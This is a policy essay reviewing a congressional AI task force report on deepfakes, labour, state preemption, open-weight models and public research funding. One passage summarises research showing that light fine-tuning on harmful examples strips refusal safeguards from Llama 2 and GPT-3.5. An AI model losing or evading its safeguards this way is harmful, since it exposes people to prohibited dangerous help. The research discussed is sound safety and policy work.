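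Even a perfect watermark showing that AI made a picture would do little for some of the victims in the chapter. A girl whose classmates share a faked nude picture of her is humiliated whether or not they believe it is real, and she needs someone to take it down.

### Johnson on work

Simon Johnson had published detailed advice on AI and jobs before the task force existed. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), he and two other MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, argued that companies could use AI either to replace workers or to help them do things they could not do before. For example, a tool could help a nurse handle cases that once needed a doctor. The economists thought companies were investing too much in replacement, and that government policy was partly to blame.

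They first proposed that Congress equalise the taxes a company pays when it hires someone and when it buys software to do the same job. An American company pays more tax when it hires, so it may automate even when the software is no better. They also asked for limits on worker surveillance, public money for research on tools that complement people, and a group of experts within government to advise agencies on which tools were worth buying.

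The education and workforce chapter is mostly about training. The members wanted better science teaching, more routes into technical jobs, and wider AI literacy, and they advised Congress to monitor how AI interacts with labour laws. These measures help people adapt to whatever AI the industry builds. The chapter has nothing comparable to the tax proposal from Johnson and his co-authors, who wanted to influence which kinds of AI get built.

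An evenly divided task force was unlikely to agree on taxing software more heavily. The economists' plan is also open to reasonable doubt, because it is hard to tell in advance which tools will replace people. A translation program may help one interpreter take on more clients and put another out of work. But the members' approach has a weakness that Johnson pointed out in his 2024 Senate testimony. If AI makes people's existing expertise obsolete, training them for new jobs works only if those jobs last long enough to justify the effort.

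### State law and the recommendation to study it

The preemption chapter's one recommendation is a study of the rules that already apply to AI in different sectors. The chapter also explains Congress's options well. Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not, and it can override state law on some subjects while leaving it alone on others.

Hartzog's published work gives a reason to be careful with ceilings. In a 2020 chapter for an AI Now collection, he discussed the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 state law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans, and asked in the title whether it was the most important law of its kind in the country. Its strength is that individuals can sue, and by 2020 they had sued Facebook and the face recognition company Clearview AI under it. He thought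 its reliance on consent was a weakness, since people click "agree" to almost anything. Congress had passed nothing similar, so a federal ceiling without strong rules of its own would have removed one of the few protections that had made companies pay.

The chapter was so even-handed that readers took opposite lessons from it. In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix gathered, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, thought it highlighted the benefits of replacing the patchwork of state laws with one national framework. Cody Venzke of the ACLU took it to mean that Congress should avoid cutting off the states' authority. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the task force "completely punts" on the issue, and feared that 2025 would bring "the mother of all regulatory patchworks", with other states copying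 a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems.

This was partly right. Texas passed a far narrower law than the one Thierer had in mind, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill like Colorado's, and Colorado postponed its own law. But California and New York both passed laws on frontier model safety in 2025, so companies did face more state rules than before, though on a different subject.

### What Congress has done since

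Congress acted fastest on faked intimate images, as several members had urged. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. It also criminalises threats to publish them, which covers some sextortion. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, with Eric Burlison, a member of the task force, voting against it.

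The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, led by the law professor Mary Anne Franks, had campaigned for years to make this abuse a federal crime. It welcomed the law's criminal penalties but not the removal rule. It feared that people would use false complaints to get lawful material taken down, because a platform with 48 hours to decide will usually delete material before checking the complaint.

At the start of 2026, before the removal rule took effect, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Senate responded that January by passing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such fakes sue the people responsible. Two task force members from opposite parties, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee, had sponsored the House version.

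Congress has done much less about automated discrimination and wrongful arrests. It has not passed the AI Civil Rights Act, which several of the civil rights groups had already endorsed when the report came out. The report advised relying on existing regulators, but in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Discrimination by software usually takes this form, since a program has no intentions to prove. Even regulators with the expertise the task force wanted may therefore pursue few of these cases.

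The dispute over state law grew well beyond the task force's modest study. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Obernolte defended the provision, while every Democrat from the task force who was still in the House opposed the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led that effort, was worried about its effect on a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices.

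Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. He also asked for a proposal for a national law that would leave the states' child safety rules in place. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so a lasting answer has to come from Congress or the courts. In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress were still arguing about which state laws a national law should replace.

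## The case for open models, and how the report argued it

The members postponed a decision on state law, but they concluded that there was "currently no reason" to restrict open-weight models. This was one of the report's most important judgements about catastrophic risk, because everyone who downloads a published model gets any dangerous ability it has. The conclusion rests on the idea of marginal risk, which a group of researchers, about half of them at universities, had worked out in detail ten months earlier.

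### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identified five differences between open and closed models. More people can use an open model, they can customise it more freely, and they can run it on their own computers. The developer cannot withdraw it and usually cannot see how people use it. These properties produce both the benefits and the dangers of open models. For example, running a model locally lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to a technology company, but it also lets a fraudster use it without the company noticing.

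Kapoor and colleagues did not think this was enough to show that open models were too dangerous. They wanted to know how much open models would increase each kind of misuse compared with a world that had only closed models and older technology such as web search. They adapted a six-step method from computer security and used it to assess earlier studies.

Their example for biological weapons was a 2023 study by Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and others. Participants posed as attackers and questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version usually refused to help, while a version without safeguards provided much more information.

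| Step | Question | What Kapoor and colleagues found in the biological study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | A clear answer: someone without training obtains and spreads a pandemic virus |
| Existing risk | How likely is this without open models? | No analysis |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the attacker's way? | A partial answer, which left out controls on materials and on DNA-making machines |
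| Marginal risk | What does the open model add? | No comparison with the web, or with closed models that users have tricked |
| Ease of defence | How well could society respond? | Proposals for legal liability and insurance, but no evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions does the answer depend on? | No analysis of how future models might change it |

The missing comparison with the web matters most. Two studies from early 2024, by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, did compare people using the internet alone with people using the internet plus a chatbot, and neither found a statistically significant difference. But both studies were small (OpenAI's had 100 participants) and could easily have missed a modest effect. They also tested models from 2023, which newer ones have far surpassed.

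Kapoor and colleagues added that information may not be the main obstacle. Someone who has read how to grow a virus still needs the skill, equipment and materials to do it. If so, restricting access to laboratory supplies may protect society better than restricting access to the instructions. The task force later gave Congress similar advice.

### What the method showed, and what it left out

Kapoor and colleagues assessed one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse: biological attacks, cyberattacks, disinformation, targeted email scams, voice-cloning scams, faked intimate images, and child sexual abuse material. Every analysis except the one on child sexual abuse material was incomplete.

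They then made their own preliminary assessments of two dangers. They judged that open models able to find security flaws in software posed a low marginal risk, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first. This judgment depended on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools.

Faked intimate images were different because people had used open models to make vast numbers of them, and could train a model to depict a particular person. Many image models were small enough to run on a laptop or phone, so getting rid of the models was no longer feasible. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against versions built for this abuse and against the distribution of the images. Congress later targeted distribution with the Take It Down Act.

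Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the six studies' incompleteness does not show that the risks are small. They also acknowledged that their method cannot weigh a model's benefits against its dangers or account for dangers that nobody has thought of. In a footnote, they set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. The method is therefore a good way to find gaps in an argument for restricting a model, but it cannot show that publishing the model is safe.

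Much of the remaining dispute is over who has the burden of proof. Six incomplete studies will reassure someone who thinks a company should be free to publish unless others can show harm, but they will alarm someone who thinks the company should first show that its model is safe, because nobody had done that work. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. The paper's choice of where to put the burden of proof was convenient for their employers, though that doesn't make its method wrong.

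### Weak safeguards and permanent copies

The chapter also cites academic evidence on the other side, about how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether chatbots still refuse after fine-tuning, in which a user trains a finished model a little further on their own examples. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers adapt. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests of kinds the companies' rules prohibited and had another model, GPT-4, score the answers.

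Training on a small number of harmful examples removed most of the safeguards in both models, at trivial cost. Examples that contained nothing openly harmful could have much the same effect. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals somewhat, so a school that adapted a chatbot for its pupils might accidentally make it less safe. Refusal training seems to make a model less likely to reveal dangerous knowledge without removing that knowledge.

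This is evidence against relying on safeguards in any model that users can retrain, open or closed. It does not contradict the marginal-risk argument, and the Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson helped write both papers. But the owner of a closed model has more ways to respond. OpenAI could inspect the data customers uploaded, close an abuser's account or repair the model for everyone. Qi and colleagues told the company about their findings before publishing them. Meta could put better safeguards in its next Llama, but anyone who had the old one could keep using it.

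Nobody can recall the old version, because the weights are a file that works without any connection to the developer. A website can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, soon after the company offered them to approved researchers. The French company Mistral deliberately released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner who could remove the file.

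The largest models are a partial exception because they need more computing power than most people own. Their users often rent it from cloud companies, which could refuse to run a dangerous model, though this wouldn't stop people from running small models on their own computers.

### What the chapter advises

The members' two key findings on open and closed systems were that open models encourage innovation and competition and that there is currently limited evidence for restricting them. They recommended that Congress encourage innovation and competition in AI, concentrate on demonstrable harms and physical threats, and continue to monitor the risks of open models. To prevent CBRN attacks, they recommended restricting the physical tools an attacker would need rather than information that is already available without AI.

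The members asked for less evidence of the benefits of open models than of the harms. Judged by the standard they applied to restrictions, the evidence for their claims about innovation was limited too. Free models plausibly help small companies compete, but Kapoor and colleagues called the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and wanted competition regulators to measure it. They also doubted that open models would weaken the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

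The advice on CBRN attacks is sensible but limited. A law against chatbots repeating information from textbooks would achieve little while people could still find those textbooks in a library. Physical controls also work against attackers who never use AI, and they could have been much tighter. In 2024, American companies that made DNA to order had no general legal duty to check what they were making or for whom. A federal scheme that year told researchers with government grants to buy only from companies that did check, but other customers could still buy from companies that didn't.

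The harder cases involve help that is not available without AI, such as working out why an experiment failed. Specialised biological models can also design molecules that do not appear in any textbook. The members' rule about existing information covers neither case. Physical controls would still help with both, but screening for known dangerous sequences may miss a new one.

### The Commerce Department's report

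The chapter's main source is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023, and NTIA received 332 public comments. NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach and quoted Kapoor and colleagues on the limits of open models' benefits, so university research reached the task force through NTIA's report as well as directly.

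NTIA defined marginal risk more strictly. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology (including smaller AI models), and greater for future open models than for those already public. The agency included the last condition because restrictions work best on models that nobody has released yet.

But comparing each model with its predecessors can miss a gradual increase in risk. If every new model is slightly more useful to an attacker than the last, none of them adds much, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. The agency saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

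NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" and to watch for signs of danger. The task force's statement that there was "currently no reason" to restrict them leads to the same policy in the short run, but it doesn't convey that the evidence was inconclusive. Someone who reads only that statement may not see why monitoring is still needed.

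An unresolved danger can be a reason for caution, particularly when a decision is permanent. Waiting six months to publish a model that turns out to be harmless deprives people of six months of use, but the danger from publishing a harmful one remains. That difference doesn't by itself justify waiting, since the lost use matters and the danger may be very unlikely. But there can still be a case for restriction when nobody can yet measure the risk.

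NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may appear only after its release. The agency therefore wanted the government to look for earlier signs. Officials would test the best closed models, since open ones tend to acquire the same abilities within months or years, and measure how far behind the open ones were. They would set thresholds in advance and could restrict access to a model that crossed them. The agency was willing to make some audits compulsory, and it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

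The members' stronger wording is partly excusable. NTIA's conclusion is less balanced than it looks. Hardly anyone claims to know that restrictions will never be appropriate, so NTIA conceded very little to those who want restrictions by saying that the evidence does not prove this. The agency also promoted its work as support for openness, describing its recommendations in the accompanying fact sheet as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available (NTIA, 2024). The members also kept the advice to monitor, and their formal finding of limited evidence is closer to the agency's view. But the phrase "no reason" is still a problem, because it treats an unanswered question as settled.

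NTIA's main conclusion also does not cover the models for which the evidence of harm was strongest. Biden's order had defined the models in question as large ones, and NTIA set its threshold at ten billion parameters. People were making fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material with much smaller models, as the agency noted.

### The four panellists

The task force heard from four people on open and closed models: Nik Marda of Mozilla, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the policy researcher Tim Fist, and Helen Toner of Georgetown. There is no record of what they told the members, but all four had published work on the subject.

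Marda co-wrote *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which came out of a meeting organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. The paper argued that the debate was too general. It broke openness down into parts, such as weights, data and code, and set out the reasons someone might want each. It also summarised the six steps from the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, with which it shared some authors.

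Solaiman had made a similar point in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which the chapter cites in its second note. She described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For example, a company can release a model in stages, or let people use it over the internet without downloading it. Solaiman thought that closed models concentrate power and that open ones make risks harder to control, so each level involves a trade-off. She had experience of this from OpenAI, which released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019 and looked for misuse along the way but found none.

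Fist was one of many co-authors of "Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper. "Frontier AI Regulation" called for safety standards, risk assessments before release and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. It also raised the concern that dangerous abilities would spread once a model's weights were public. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with everything in the paper, so it is only a rough guide to Fist's own views.

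Toner had also co-written a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which suggested that researchers might sometimes need to assess the risks before publishing their work. But she gave Kapoor and colleagues extensive feedback on their paper. In an essay of April 2025, after the task force had finished, she argued that trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading was the wrong approach, and that society should use the time between the first model with a new ability and the first cheap copy to prepare its defences.

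None of these works called for a ban on open weights, and all of them treated openness as potentially both beneficial and harmful. "Currently no reason" is a stronger claim than any of them made.

### Open-weight models since the report

In January 2025, a month after the task force finished, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning models. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, listed the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes legal protection for American companies that publish their own.

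This weakens the case for an American restriction. If Congress had stopped Meta from publishing a model, people could have downloaded a Chinese one of similar ability, so the restriction would have prevented little misuse. NTIA had warned in 2024 that if other countries with capable developers did not also restrict open weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. But the misuse is no less dangerous when a strong Chinese model is available, so governments have to rely more on defences or on an agreement with China.

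They may not have much time to prepare those defences. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, as Hedlin reported. NTIA had wanted the American government to make this kind of measurement, which gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have between a closed model showing a worrying ability in tests and an open model matching it.

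The Trump administration encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which presented them as a way to spread American technology. A year later, it considered banning or limiting them amid worry about Chinese models, according to Masnick (2026), a critic of the idea. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups published a statement against "premature restrictions", according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signers included Mozilla and Hugging Face, Marda's and Solaiman's employers at the time of the panel. They conceded that developers lose control of released weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

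Masnick wrote that OpenAI and Google joined late and that Anthropic did not join. Anthropic still opposed blanket bans, as did Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Opponents of blanket bans can still disagree about narrower limits. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thought that export controls could help only if the government applied them at the right points.

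Obernolte has worked on legislation for something close to the monitoring that the task force recommended. In June 2026 the House science committee approved his bill to give the federal AI standards office a permanent basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In July he and Scott Franklin, another task force member, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A company that publishes its weights would find some of these duties harder to meet, because it may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer.

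Other members want to help American open models compete. A bill that was advancing in September would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had yet reached the House floor. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

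## The case for public research money and computing for universities

No university can afford to train a model like those of the leading AI companies, which is one reason professors value the open-weight models that companies publish. Many academics also asked Congress for research grants and public computing power, so that they could build and test models without depending on a company. The task force held no panel on research funding, but its members accepted most of the academics' argument. They did not say how much Congress should spend, and the main dispute since then has been over how much to cut research funding.

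### What universities lacked

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $78 million, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. That March, the Washington Post reported that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. Meta planned to have 350,000 of its preferred type by the end of the year.

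Universities can still train small models. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University showed in 2024 that four processors could reproduce a model with one billion parameters in 18 days. Its original developers had used 64 processors for three days. But a model of that size has few of the abilities that worried lawmakers, so researchers cannot learn much from it about why a frontier model deceives its users or how well it can write malicious software.

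Researchers have also been leaving universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Pay explains part of this, but anyone who wants to work on the largest models also has to join a company that has them. The loss can hurt the economy as well as the universities. Finance researchers Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that when AI professors left for companies, students from their former universities founded fewer AI start-ups.

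The universities' strongest argument is their independence. Companies choose which questions their researchers study and can withhold the results, whereas professors can publish unwelcome findings, as Feizi did on watermarks. But professors may still need a company's permission to use its model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that many published studies had used. Nobody could have repeated those studies without it. OpenAI was not obliged to restore access, but did so for researchers after they complained.

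### Why pay for what companies already do?

Companies were already spending far more on AI than the government. Ahmed and his co-authors put the AI research budgets of American non-defence agencies at $1.5 billion in 2021, about what one company laboratory, DeepMind, had spent in 2019. Companies also did some fundamental research and made it freely available. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. If the government paid a university to train its own version of GPT-4, the result would be worse than the original, which people could already use for $20 a month.

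Good research on large models can also be cheap, as Qi and colleagues showed when they tested chatbots' safeguards. For work like this, professors need access to models and time to study them more than they need a supercomputer.

This is a good argument against a public rival to the frontier companies, but a weaker one against public research in general. A company has little reason to pay for a study that may show its hiring software discriminates, or for a test that would also make all its competitors' products safer. The members made the same distinction in a passage quoted by the AAU, writing that the government funds AI research "in areas where the industry lacks incentives to invest" and giving public health and weather prediction as examples.

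Companies do pay for some university research on subjects that are awkward for them, but their money may influence the research. In 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, each promised up to $10 million for research on fairness in AI. The NSF chose the winners without Amazon's involvement. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler still objected in *Nature* that industry should not have such influence over research into its own products. Even if Amazon never interfered, professors who hoped for another grant might have avoided criticising it.

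In 2021, the AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society warned that the government could end up paying big technology companies to supply a national research cloud, which would strengthen the companies it was meant to make universities less dependent on. Whether this happens depends on who owns the machines. Researchers who use a university supercomputer depend less on cloud companies than those who use vouchers for Microsoft's cloud, though both may rely on Nvidia's chips.

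### How NAIRR came about

The idea for a national research cloud came largely from universities. In March 2020 Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who led Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called for one, and other leading universities joined them. Congress took up the proposal in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence law that it passed over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The Act ordered the NSF and the White House science office to assemble a group of experts to design the cloud, called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), but did not create the cloud itself.

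Academics had a much larger formal role in this group than in the House task force's meetings. Four of its twelve members came from universities, four from government and four from private organisations. The academics were Li, the economist Julia Lane of New York University, and two supercomputing specialists, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the University of Texas at Austin. The group also met in public and heard from other researchers. Ian Foster of the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory spoke at its third meeting about a related plan for a "National Discovery Cloud", according to a CRA bulletin.

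The group published its plan in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources. At least one computer was to be powerful enough to train a model with a trillion parameters. An independent operator would run the system for $55 million to $65 million a year.

Even this plan would not have given any single university team enough computing power to keep up with companies such as OpenAI. Its budget averaged about $430 million a year, which thousands of researchers in every branch of science would have shared. They could have trained medium-sized models and run large experiments on published ones, which is enough for most independent research.

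Congress did not fund the plan. President Biden ordered a pilot in October 2023, and the NSF opened it three months later. The task force's report gives the pilot's budget as $30 million for fiscal year 2024, less than half the estimated cost of the computing for GPT-4. The pilot made 35 awards at first and later more than 100. Companies donated much of what it offered. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Together, these two suppliers pledged more than the government spent on the pilot that year. AI Now's warning fits the pilot quite well, although researchers also got time on federal and university supercomputers.

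### What the task force recommended

The research chapter has seven findings and twelve recommendations. The findings credit decades of federal investment for America's lead in AI, and universities for new discoveries, trained researchers and thousands of companies. The chapter also mentions the 27 AI research institutes, including TRAILS at Maryland, that the government has funded with $500 million in total, or about $18.5 million each.

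The recommendations are more cautious than the findings.

| Subject | What universities wanted | What the members advised |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | More federal money, preferably with a target | Continued support through agencies such as the NSF, with no amount |
| Computing and data | A law and a budget for NAIRR | Examining NAIRR; developing infrastructure and data for research |
| Technology transfer | Not a prominent request | Making it easier to bring university research to market |
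| Duplication | No request | Avoiding redundant research |

The other recommendations include monitoring AI's effects on different industries, working with companies on research, helping to develop international standards, and improving how people evaluate AI systems.

The task force's advice on NAIRR is oddly weak. The University of California had asked Bera to help authorise and fund the programme, and the task force told Congress to "examine" it. But Congress had already been examining NAIRR for four years. Three task force members, Obernolte, Eshoo and Beyer, had helped introduce the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to establish it permanently in law. The House Science Committee approved that bill on 11 September 2024 (Axios, 2024), three months before the task force published its advice. There is little sign that the members doubted the programme, so they probably chose the word "examine" because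 they had decided not to endorse particular bills.

Technology transfer means turning research into products, usually when a university licenses a patent or a professor starts a company. It would naturally appeal to a task force that put innovation first, but it fits poorly with the members' own reason for public funding. Investors are most willing to pay for research that can quickly become a product, while a better test for bias may never make money. A university that measures its success in spin-off companies will tend to favour research that can be sold quickly.

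The advice to avoid redundant research answers the complaint that public money merely duplicates private work, but it could do harm if officials read it too broadly. When a company reports that its model is safe, the most useful thing an outside researcher can do is repeat the test, even though the company has already run it. Nobody outside the company can trust the result until someone else gets the same one.

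### How universities reacted

The AAU welcomed the report, highlighting its support for the NSF and the Energy Department's Office of Science and its emphasis on the NAIRR pilot. It did not object to the wording on NAIRR, perhaps because it lobbies Congress every year and would gain little by criticising its allies there.

The CRA thought the task force was "sending the right signals and saying the right things", and it wanted legislation to follow. It also pointed out that the report set no spending target for AI research, whereas the Senate's roadmap had recommended at least $32 billion a year outside defence. The CRA does not appear to have published a request to the task force beforehand, so its reaction is the best evidence of what it had hoped for.

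The lack of a target may not have reduced universities' funding much. Non-defence agencies were spending less than $2 billion a year on AI research, and the NSF's entire budget, for every science it supports, was about $9 billion, so Congress was unlikely to provide $32 billion. Such figures also do not guarantee funding. An authorisation permits Congress to spend money on a programme, but a separate appropriation, usually made every year, provides it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $15.6 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2024, but the agency received $9.1 billion.

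Computing researchers kept making the same requests after the report came out. When the new Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, it received 8,755 responses, according to the CRA, which organised one of them. AIwire's *CRA Urges Federal Support for Academic AI Research* (2025) lists NAIRR and energy-efficient AI among the association's priorities.

### NAIRR since the report

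Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the bill again, 29–0. The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) includes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies, among the bill's supporters. Some of those companies sell the chips and cloud services that researchers would use, so they have commercial as well as civic reasons to support it.

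The CREATE AI Act had unanimous support in committee but has not passed. In a statement from her office, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she hoped the House would take up this and the committee's other AI bills before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors of the CREATE AI Act would have to introduce it a third time.

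In June 2026, Obernolte also produced a discussion draft of a broader bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Roll Call reported that it would put NAIRR into law together with rules for frontier models and the preemption of many state AI laws. A large package can help pass a popular measure that would never get floor time by itself, but this one ties NAIRR to preemption, which has divided Congress for more than a year. Hardly anyone in Congress objects to NAIRR, yet universities could lose their programme because of an unrelated dispute.

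NAIRR has meanwhile continued without a law authorising it. According to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is turning it into a permanent programme. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The centre will run NAIRR's website, train its users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, according to the NSF, and has over 25 private partners.

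The San Diego centre will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Norman had directed the San Diego centre and Stanzione the Texas one, so two of the four academics who designed NAIRR came from the institutions that will operate it. Few American universities have ever run computers on this scale, so the overlap is not very suspicious, but it does show that universities benefit from NAIRR as contractors as well as users.

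The permanent programme is much smaller than the one the design group planned. The operations centre will get $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the 2023 plan set aside for an operator. In August 2026 the NSF announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional centres for AI computing, and it has also announced $83 million for data systems. Total funding for the three is $218 million, compared with $2.6 billion in the plan. This comparison leaves out some large computers that the NSF pays for from other budgets and resources that companies still donate, but these would not close the gap. Computing for frontier models has also become much more expensive since 2023.

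### The fight over the NSF's budget

A researcher with free computing time still needs money for a salary and students, which usually comes from a grant. The NSF's total budget therefore matters more to most university researchers than NAIRR does, and President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut that budget by more than half.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
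|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $4.0 billion | $7 billion | A modest increase on 2026 | Undecided in early December 2026 |

Congress rejected most of the first cut. Trump signed the 2026 budget on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), and the NSF's funding fell only a few per cent from the year before. Ten weeks later his administration asked for nearly the same cut again. The request would take $4.8 billion from the agency, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

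The task force advised continued federal support for basic research, but House appropriators proposed $7 billion for the NSF for 2027, a 20% cut and the same amount they had proposed the year before (FABBS, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*, 2026). The full Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The Senate's Republican-led committee did not publish its own draft until November. That draft would raise the NSF's budget slightly (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, so Congress must agree on a figure or extend the deadline by then. If the two chambers compromise as they did for 2026, the result will be closer to the Senate's figure.

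An enacted budget does not fully protect research either. In spring 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants after announcing that research on diversity and misinformation no longer matched its priorities. Some research on present harms falls under those headings. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* argues that Congress should write stronger protections into the spending bills, because otherwise the administration can delay or redirect money meant for science.

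### Was any of the money for safety?

The task force did not recommend a specific share of AI research funding for safety. In *Science* in May 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors had called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. The task force's members supported work on evaluating AI but left Congress and the agencies to decide how much funding it should get.

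Funders had set money aside for safety research before. In 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, started a programme on the safety of systems that learn from data, and its first grants totalled $10.9 million. The NAIRR pilot at first gave priority to research on safe and trustworthy AI, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and AI's social effects. When the NSF announced NAIRR's operations centre in 2026, it wrote about scientific discovery and American leadership but did not mention safety.

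Reserving a fixed share of funding for safety research has drawbacks. Researchers are good at relabeling their existing work to suit a funder, and almost any attempt to make a model more reliable could count as safety research. But by the task force's own reasoning, safety research has a stronger claim to public money than most AI research, because a company that funds it bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone.

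The administration wants to spend more on the government's own testing. Its 2027 request would raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates frontier models, by $16 million, to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee. The increase would help pay for 34 new staff working on AI. Officials can test models that companies would not share with academics, but they answer to the administration, so their work does not replace independent research.

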